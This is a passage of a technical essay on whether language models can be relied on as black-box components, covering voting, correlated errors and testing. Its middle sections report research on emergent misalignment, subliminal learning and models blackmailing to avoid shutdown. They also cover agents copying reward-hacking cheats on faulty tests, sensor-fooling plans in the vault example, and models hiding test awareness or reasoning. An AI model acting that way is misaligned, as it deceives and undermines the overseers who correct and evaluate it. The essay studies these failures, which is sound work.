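Voting makes errors more likely on any step where a wrong answer is the most likely one. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and a single rival gets 60%, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of success to 16%, and a lead of ten reduces it to less than 2%. One such step in a million limits the whole task to the same chance of success. The right answer can win with less than half of the votes, but only if the wrong votes are split so that no single wrong answer is more likely.

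An average error rate can't show whether such steps exist. The three boxes below all answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly:

| Box | One answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate on every question | 90% | 97.2% | Almost 100% |
| 93% accurate on most questions, 33% on one in 20 | 90% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

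A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) covers all three boxes. It assumes that the voters are independent given everything they have in common, such as the question and their training. As the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the fraction of cases in which those common factors push accuracy below a half. For the middle box that fraction is one in 20, and three votes already bring the error rate close to it.

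Many engineers use a simpler correction, which replaces $N$ votes with an effective number,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts at $\rho = 0.3$, which count as only 2.6. At $\rho = 0.1$, a thousand votes count as about ten. The formula is a useful warning, but it describes how much the share of votes varies and not where the majority ends up. If the common factors never push accuracy below a half, a large enough vote still reaches the right answer despite the correlation.

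Real models often resemble the second and third boxes. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models planned workflows, and a program chose the plan that came up most often. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the program chose the same wrong plan again in a separate run on 24 of 25 tasks. Many of these plans had a valid structure but used the wrong tool or passed the wrong result between steps. Changing how the model generated plans made almost no difference for Qwen, with the same wrong plan chosen under both methods on 14 of 15 tasks, but it made much more difference for GPT-4o mini, where this happened on only five of 22.

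*Model Capability Dominates* tested another remedy on competition mathematics by giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, so that their errors might differ. This did not help, and the choice of model mattered far more. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that voting over three differently worded requests about legal documents gained only 0.19 to 1.11 percentage points, at three times the cost of a single call. Voting showed no clear benefit on an extra set of documents.

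### Accuracy that falls along the way

The formula $p^t$ also assumes that the box is as accurate on its hundredth step as on its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with an easy task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, kept a correct total for 15 turns in less than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its success rate would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

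Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a perfect history, larger models did better, and the very largest were almost always right. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, even for the largest models. Sinha and his co-authors call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

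Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, avoided the problem. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong as when every one was right. In ordinary models, removing the earlier turns from the conversation reduced the effect, but telling the models to check their own work did not fully eliminate it. Majority voting only slightly increased the length of task they could complete.

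Self-conditioning matters most to programs that can tolerate some errors. If one mistake ruins the task, only the box's accuracy before its first mistake matters. If a box errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% after that, it completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, the same as with a constant 1% rate. But it makes about 2.5 errors on average, instead of one. A program designed to tolerate a single error would fail much more often than its designer would expect from a 1% error rate.

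The million-step program avoided this danger by starting every call from scratch. Each call gave the model the current positions and the previous move, but none of its earlier answers, so a confused answer that lost the vote could not affect later steps.

### Copies that fail together

A programmer who doesn't trust one box may add another, for example to check the first one's work. If each fails on 10% of tasks and the failures are independent, both fail on only 1%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the assumption of independence on 18,000 tasks, using a program rather than a model to score the results. In a third of the tasks, one copy of the model Mistral Small 24B handed its work to another copy. The first copy failed on 39.4% of these tasks and the second on 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6%, but both failed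 on 36.3%. At least one copy failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of them, or 90%.

With the same 90% overlap, two copies that each fail on 10% of tasks would both fail on about 9.5%. The second copy would succeed where the first failed on only one task in 200. The overlap might be different at a lower failure rate, so the odds ratio is a useful check. It divides the odds that the second copy fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 for independent failures and was about 784 here. Keeping it at 784 gives a joint failure rate of about 9.0%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of measure.

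Some of the overlap could have come from the handover, since a bad result from the first copy makes the second one's job harder. But the association was also strong when the copies never saw each other's output. In one such arrangement, both copies failed on about 83% to 85% of the tasks where at least one did. Shared weaknesses must therefore account for much of the effect.

Replacing the second copy with a different model made failures less correlated, but they were still far from independent. The odds ratio fell to about 130 with another model from the same company and about 107 with a model from a different company. Choosing a model from a different company rather than the same one made no consistent difference.

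Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency across more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard with four-option questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors, but checking their answers against another model's will catch a smaller share of those errors.

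The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of exam questions. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions, and people might also choose the same wrong options. A vote fails in the same way whatever leads the voters to the wrong answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on a panel of models. The majority answer from 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a program with a reliable way to score answers could have done far better than either. Using another model to score the answers brings back the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

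A panel can still be useful if the designer allows for these correlations. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. It then used the fitted model to choose how many yes votes the panel should require when wrongly accepting an item is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse. The fitted model predicted the losses on new items, and the best number of votes sometimes differed from the number that would be chosen by assuming independent errors.

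### Reliability without independence

Correlated failures make a backup less reliable but can make a chain more reliable, because a backup needs only one part to succeed and a chain needs both. In the experiment with two copies of Mistral Small, both copies would have succeeded on 38% of tasks if their failures had been independent. They actually both succeeded on 60%, because they failed on the same tasks. Multiplying success rates therefore underestimated the chain's reliability, and multiplying failure rates overestimated the backup's.

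If we don't know how errors are related, the chance that all $t$ steps succeed can be anywhere from $\max(0, 1 - t(1-p))$ to $p$. It is lowest when no run contains more than one error, and highest when all the errors fall in the same runs. For 69 steps at 99% each, the range is 31% to 99%, which includes the 50% from the start of this section. From 100 steps onwards, the lower limit is zero.

Measuring how often parts succeed together can narrow this range. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four copies of one model on 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. From the success rates of single copies and pairs, allowing for sampling error, they could guarantee only that all four would succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%.

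Fitting a standard statistical model to the pairs gives a more precise figure, but it can be wrong in a way that more data won't reveal. Bhardwaj and his co-authors constructed a case with three parts that each succeed 60% of the time. A common model of correlation, fitted to the single and paired rates, predicts that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time, but the true figure is 33.0%. With 250 simulated tasks, the model's lower confidence limit was below the true figure in 36% of trials, instead of the intended 95%. With 2,000 tasks, this fell to 1%, because the extra data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. They chose this case to be as bad as possible, so it doesn't contradict the good predictions for the panel of 28 models. But a programmer can't tell from data on pairs alone which of the two situations applies.

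## Finding what an input-output description leaves out

An error rate describes how a box behaved when somebody measured it. A programmer who later relies on that figure assumes that nothing else about the system matters, such as how its developers trained it, what else is in the prompt, or what it computed but did not return. This assumption is safe for a sorting routine, whose code does one job. But a language model uses the same parameters for every job, and researchers have found several ways it can meet the contract for one ability and still surprise the people who rely on it.

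### Training on one task changes others

Training a model to do one task differently can change how it does unrelated tasks. The black-box model leaves this out, because it lets a programmer replace the box that writes code without affecting the box that answers questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to behave safely, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, while none of the original model's were. This effect is now called emergent misalignment.

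Betley and colleagues also made a version of the data with the same flawed code, but in which the user asked for insecure code for a class. Training on this version did not make the model hostile. Someone grading only the code could not tell the two datasets apart, so the effect must have come from what the examples implied about whoever was writing the replies.

Later researchers produced the same effect with risky financial advice and bad advice about car maintenance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each one. The lowest-voted answers did more damage, but even the highest-voted answers made the models less well aligned on unrelated questions, so a developer can cause the problem with data that seems harmless.

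In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, a model that fitted its narrow dataset more closely also behaved worse elsewhere. They tried to prevent this by varying how quickly training adjusted the parameters, but found no run that learned the financial advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. They tested this on only one model and one dataset, so another method might still succeed.

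The damage also varied between questions, whose average harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 (higher is better). A developer who tested only the questions near 99 would conclude that fine-tuning had changed almost nothing.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love some animal, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the teacher's instructions, and afterwards it may name the teacher's animal as its own favourite. The effect appeared when the teacher and student had started as the same model, or nearly the same one, so someone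 checking the training data for anything suspicious could not have predicted it from the numbers alone.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how robust this is. LoRA uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. The size of that addition depends on a number called the rank. They trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 number lists from each teacher, then asked it 50 questions 100 times each. The model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The next table shows how often it did so after learning from a wolf-loving teacher at rank 8, with a standard opening instruction saying it was ChatGPT.

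| Opening instruction during the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT…", as in training | 97.9% |
| None | 13.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | 0.9% |

At rank 256 the first figure fell to 17.9%, and the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the model's parameters. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. Their evidence is good for the small open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

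Fragility makes an accident less likely but harder to notice. Someone who tested this student with no opening instruction would see 13.0%, which is not far from normal, but a user whose software added the ChatGPT instruction would hear about wolves nearly every time.

### Good conduct that stays where it was taught

If bad conduct can spread from one narrow task, good conduct might spread just as easily. Anthropic had reason to investigate this because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios where someone planned to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets, then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

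| Added training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | About 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

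The second row is surprising because the rate fell by only a third, even though every example showed an AI refusing a temptation very much like those in the test. The examples in the last row were much less like the test. In them, the AI only advised a user who faced a dilemma, whereas in the test the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act on it. A small set of these conversations worked as well as a set of text 28 times larger that was written to resemble the test.

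The last two rows are especially hard to fit to the black-box model. Judged by these scenarios alone, the two AI models meet the same contract, so a programmer should be able to use either one. But the model trained on advice did better in a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report something similar in released models. Unlike Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the test. It almost never committed blackmail, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

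Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the experiments with Sonnet 4, where training had sometimes generalized well and sometimes poorly, but it suggests that the method that succeeded there doesn't solve the problem in general. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that they didn't fully understand why their methods worked, and that they had mostly tried them on small and medium-sized models.

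*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best opposing evidence. In the study, AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

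Distinguishing new tests of a known failure from failures that nobody has described makes these results easier to reconcile. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and their fixes carried over to other tests of the same failures. The training that disappointed Kutasov and colleagues also did well on the failure it targeted, but fell short on others. A contract can only mention failures that somebody has thought of, and training already seems to handle those best.

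### Goals that nobody meant to train

Blackmail to prevent a shutdown is also an example of the unwanted goals that may arise while developers build an ability. Christiano left such goals out of his 2014 problem. When he announced *The steering problem*, he wrote that he had come to suspect steering was a smaller share of the whole problem than he had first thought. A precise statement of the rest would probably include the steering problem, but he doubted that anyone could write one without knowing how developers would build AI.

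The investigation at Anthropic supports that doubt. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training for good conduct might have rewarded blackmail by mistake, or training for skills such as programming might have had a bad side effect. They favoured the third, that neither kind of training had covered situations like these. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text that included a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines.

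If this is right, Claude was in effect continuing a story. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits the idea that its good conduct was partly tied to the name Claude. Training on invented stories about decent AI characters helped, although the stories were not about blackmail. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave), reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness also improved behaviour, which counts against the idea that such training had caused the problem.

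Christiano could not have written this explanation in 2014, because it depends on a system that learns from human fiction before anyone trains it as an assistant. A contract for planning or programming would not have revealed the problem either, because an agent can be excellent at planning and use that ability to work out whom to blackmail.

### The rest of the prompt

A language model's input is its whole context, but a contract for an ability usually describes only the part that states the task. The rest of the context can also affect performance. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions, each with two possible answers, and it got every one right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

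In these cases the model picked the wrong letter instead of refusing to answer, and a program reading the output can't distinguish that from an honest mistake. Goel and colleagues then reduced the activity of a single feature inside the model, a pattern associated with refusing, and accuracy returned to 93%. The model still had the ability, but a sentence that didn't change the question had kept the model from using it. They describe this as preliminary work on one small model, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

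Other agents' work can have a larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found this using programming problems with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Each agent was instructed not to write code that treated the test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

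Agents running on GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which a program had marked "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced much of the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone with this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 in teams without it.

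Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Suppose a programmer measures the 7% rate on single agents and then runs a team of 16. If the agents act independently in the first round, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them cheats. If one does, its code passes the visible tests, so the program marks it as accepted and the other 15 agents read it. At the rate Vaid measured, about 14 of them will then cheat. The 7% rate was accurate for agents that had not seen another agent's work.

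Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Agents apparently treated acceptance as permission, since they often cited it in their written reasoning, but even a rejected cheat showed them code that passed the test. Cheating could also continue after the example was gone. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. Among fresh agents that received only written notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's own earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes, except that here the example came from someone else.

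These results don't show that the agents fell below human level. Nobody gave human programmers the same file, and Vaid based the prediction that acceptance would spread cheating on research into how people follow each other's example. Not every model responded this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite ranking in another setting, where an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model. All of Vaid's tasks involved a faulty programming test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

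### A predictor that doesn't mention the camera

So far, the models have done things that a tester could in principle observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that does its job perfectly but leaves out the one fact its owner needs.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A trained predictor receives video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, such as closing doors or moving equipment, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and a search program looks for actions that lead to a video they like. The actions are too many and too complicated for the people to follow.

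Suppose one plan bars the doors and has a 95% chance of keeping the diamond safe and in view. Another lets a thief take the diamond but slides a photograph of it in front of the camera, and has a 99.9% chance of producing a perfect picture. The search program chooses the second plan. The predictor has made no error, because the camera will show a diamond. It must have somehow taken the photograph into account to predict this picture, but its contract only requires it to output the video.

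The obvious remedy is to ask the predictor what happened. Developers could add a "reporter", a further part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" They would train it on situations in which people are sure what happened, then hope that its answers are also true in situations that people can't judge. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into words, while the *human simulator* computes what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

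| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect photograph | No | Yes |

The training data can include the first three situations, because people know the answers. People can't label the fourth correctly, so the data doesn't favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If people make mistakes when labelling the first three, the data favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

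This also exposes a weakness in the contract for question-answering. A Hugh-level box's judgements must never be predictably worse than Hugh's. If Hugh sees the same video and list of actions, the human simulator gives exactly the judgements he would, so it meets the contract on every question, including the one about the stolen diamond. Christiano's 2014 definition therefore allows a system to agree with Hugh even when it has information showing that he is wrong.

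One response is to install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a more capable system may find plans that fool all the sensors, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Another response is that real models are messier than the example, in which both the predictor and the people reason with networks of linked probabilities. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so a single possible failure is enough for them to reject a method. They therefore show that a reporter could turn out to be a human simulator, but don't estimate how often this would happen.

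Current models sometimes leave things they have worked out out of their answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The reasoning that many models write before an answer may also reveal less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

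### Writing a longer contract

A defender of the black-box model could reply that all these failures come from incomplete contracts. If wording or teammates' work matters, the contract should specify it. This is formally right, because a language model with fixed parameters is still a box that turns a context into a probability for each possible output, even when it acts as an agent that cheats.

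The reply works well when the programmer controls the inputs. A contract can require a fixed opening instruction, which would settle whether the student model in the number experiment produces text about wolves. The million-step program prevented self-conditioning by starting every call afresh. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep most cheats from gaining approval. A programmer could go further and bar agents from reading each other's code. That condition is short and easy to check, but it removes much of the reason for having a team.

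Fine-tuning is manageable too, provided that each contract applies to one exact version of the model. A developer who trains a model on financial advice then has a new black box and must test its other abilities again. This takes far more work than testing the financial advice, because nobody can say in advance which abilities are unaffected.

The list becomes unmanageable when many features of the context matter and their effects depend on each other. If 20 features can each be present or absent, there are more than a million combinations. A contract could still be short if each feature always had the same effect, but Vaid's experiments show that effects can vary. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's code had no label, and 82% did when it was labelled "accepted". The effect of a feature can also depend on the model. A note admitting that the test was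 faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6-luna.

A programmer who kept adding such entries would end up with a table of how one model responds to every context. A contract is useful because it is much shorter than the thing it describes and remains true when someone replaces the box. The table would have neither advantage, and the easiest way to look up an entry would be to run the model.

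Even the complete table would describe only the model's present answers, not how further training would change them. Two models could give identical answers to every prompt and still respond differently to the same training data, because training acts on parameters, which the table doesn't contain. In the vault example, a contract can easily require the reporter to "report what the predictor has worked out about the diamond". But in the cases that matter, people don't know the right answer, so they can't check from the outputs whether the reporter does this.

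Looking inside a model can sometimes replace a long list with a short explanation. Goel and colleagues restored most of 129 withheld answers by adjusting one feature, without listing the phrases that make the model withhold them. Before fine-tuning a model, Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity that each test question produced, and used these recordings to predict how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning. Their predictions explained only 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, but they are still useful for deciding what to test first.

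## Testing a real system and checking its outputs

Interpretability researchers can rarely show from a model's internals that it meets a contract, so programmers mostly rely on evidence from its outputs. They can estimate how often the model fails by testing it before use, or they can check each answer as it arrives and discard the bad ones.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a box fails on a fraction $f$ of queries, and its failures are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures:

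$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A tester needs 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand, and 3 million to support one in a million. The program that wrote a reply one bit at a time could tolerate about one error in 9,500 answers, which would take about 28,500 trials without a failure to support. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.74/n$, so the tester would need about 4,740 trials to support the claim of one in a thousand.

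Somebody also has to score the answers. At a minute each, scoring 3 million answers would take one person 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. Testing for very low failure rates is therefore practical only when a computer can do the scoring.

A box that fails at exactly the limit still passes this test one time in 20. If a developer tests 20 such boxes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and a customer who sees only that result will be misled. The test also rejects many good boxes. To have a 90% chance of passing, a box must have a failure rate of about 1/28 of the limit.

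Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability*, analyses a test that controls both kinds of mistake. The tester chooses a target reliability $p_1$, a lower level $p_0$ and the largest acceptable chance $\varepsilon$ of a wrong verdict. A program then draws questions at random and keeps a running total. Each right answer adds $\ln(p_1/p_0)$, and each wrong one adds $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$, which is negative. The box passes when the total reaches

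$$A = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}$$

and fails when the total falls to $-A$. With a target of 95% and a lower level of 90%, a right answer adds 0.054 and a wrong one subtracts 0.693, so one mistake cancels about 13 right answers. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, $A$ is 3.66, and a box that makes no mistakes passes after 68 questions.

For a box that meets the target, Wang's formula gives these upper limits on the average number of questions:

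| Target | Lower level | Chance of a wrong verdict | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 261 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.1% | 496 |
| 95% | 94% | 5% | 4,105 |

Making a wrong verdict 50 times less likely requires fewer than twice as many questions, but raising the lower level from 90% to 94% requires almost 16 times as many. When the two levels are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of questions. Wang also proves that when $\varepsilon$ is very small, no other test based on right and wrong answers can do much better, even if it uses the earlier answers to choose each question. If the box's true reliability lies between the two levels, the test may run for a long time, and its verdict carries no guarantee.

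These results assume that the trials are independent, the questions come from a fixed distribution and the scoring rule is right. Wang allows another model to do the scoring, but the test then certifies only how often that model would accept the answers.

### Time horizons as a measured contract

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measurements of what AI agents can do, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

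This figure works like a contract once someone states its terms, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does for the earlier set of tasks. These come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. The human times come from professionals with about five years' experience on average. They don't know the project, so someone who works on it every day would probably be faster. The times come mostly from successful attempts and don't reflect how often people fail, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model is Hugh-level at two-hour tasks.

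The success rate matters most to a programmer who wants to build on the model. METR's horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Its method fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises, so we can extend the curve to see what it implies:

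| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | About 29 seconds (extrapolated) |

The extrapolated figures are rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. If so, shortening a task from 25 minutes to nine would hardly raise GPT-5's success rate, and its true 90% horizon could be well below nine minutes. If the newest models have the same ratio between their 80% and 50% horizons as GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about five hours, though the ratio may have changed.

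A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that a second attempt has an even chance of working. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, but six runs of a task that the model always fails provide little more information than one.

Long tasks are also scarce. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. Even if those 31 were a random sample of such tasks and a model completed them all, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 9%. The shortage made estimates for strong models very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

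The human times add more uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of the length of task a programmer can safely give them.

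The restriction to checkable tasks also matters, because models did worse on the work in the November update that needed more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's study of its own staff's work found a similar gap.

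### Why a passed test may not carry over

A test result is a weak contract in Bottou's sense, and it gets weaker as use moves away from the test. If no kind of input is more than $k$ times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times the rate in the test. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is one in a thousand if use matches the test exactly, and one in a hundred if some inputs have become ten times as common. The test gives no limit for inputs that could never have appeared in it.

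A programmer rarely knows $k$ for a language model, because nobody has a list of the kinds of input it will receive. Wang notes that an engineer may choose a model for its strong benchmark scores and still not know how it responds on the engineer's task.

One remedy is to define the conditions the tests covered and check during use that they still hold. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a care robot that must visit three rooms. One room is closed for a medical procedure, so the system blocks that part of the plan. A corridor is dim but still within the approved conditions, so the robot may use it at reduced speed. This works when sensors can measure the conditions. It is much harder to tell whether a paragraph of English falls within the conditions a test covered. Bensalem and colleagues list two related problems as unsolved: estimating guarantees from runs that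 aren't independent, and keeping those guarantees valid as conditions drift.

A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, describes more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated. Such signs make test results harder to interpret, though they don't show that a model behaves better when it detects a test.

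Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 queries when it recognises a test and once in 100 in ordinary use. It has a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 trials in a test, and if it does, the tester will report an upper limit on the failure rate that is ten times too low. More trials would only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Testers can make recognition harder by taking questions from records of real use. This is difficult for agents, because one that moves money or sends emails needs a simulated world to act in, and flaws in the simulation may reveal that it is being tested.

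### Checking every answer

If a program checks each answer during use, we don't have to assume that the test resembled the real work. The clearest example is a proof checker, which accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from fixed rules. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

Suppose a model writes proofs and 99% of them are wrong. A sound checker rejects all the wrong ones, so every statement whose proof passes is true, although the user may wait a long time for one. Computer scientists call this guarantee partial correctness, meaning that any answer the program returns is right, but it may not return one. Total correctness also requires the program to finish with an answer. The checker provides partial correctness however bad the model is, but only a better model or more attempts can make an answer more likely.

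If the checker accepts a proof made of 1,000 smaller results, the whole proof is correct, no matter how often the model went wrong while writing it. A model that can't retry still has only a $p^t$ chance of finishing a long chain of steps, but if it can retry, a failed attempt uses up only time and computing power.

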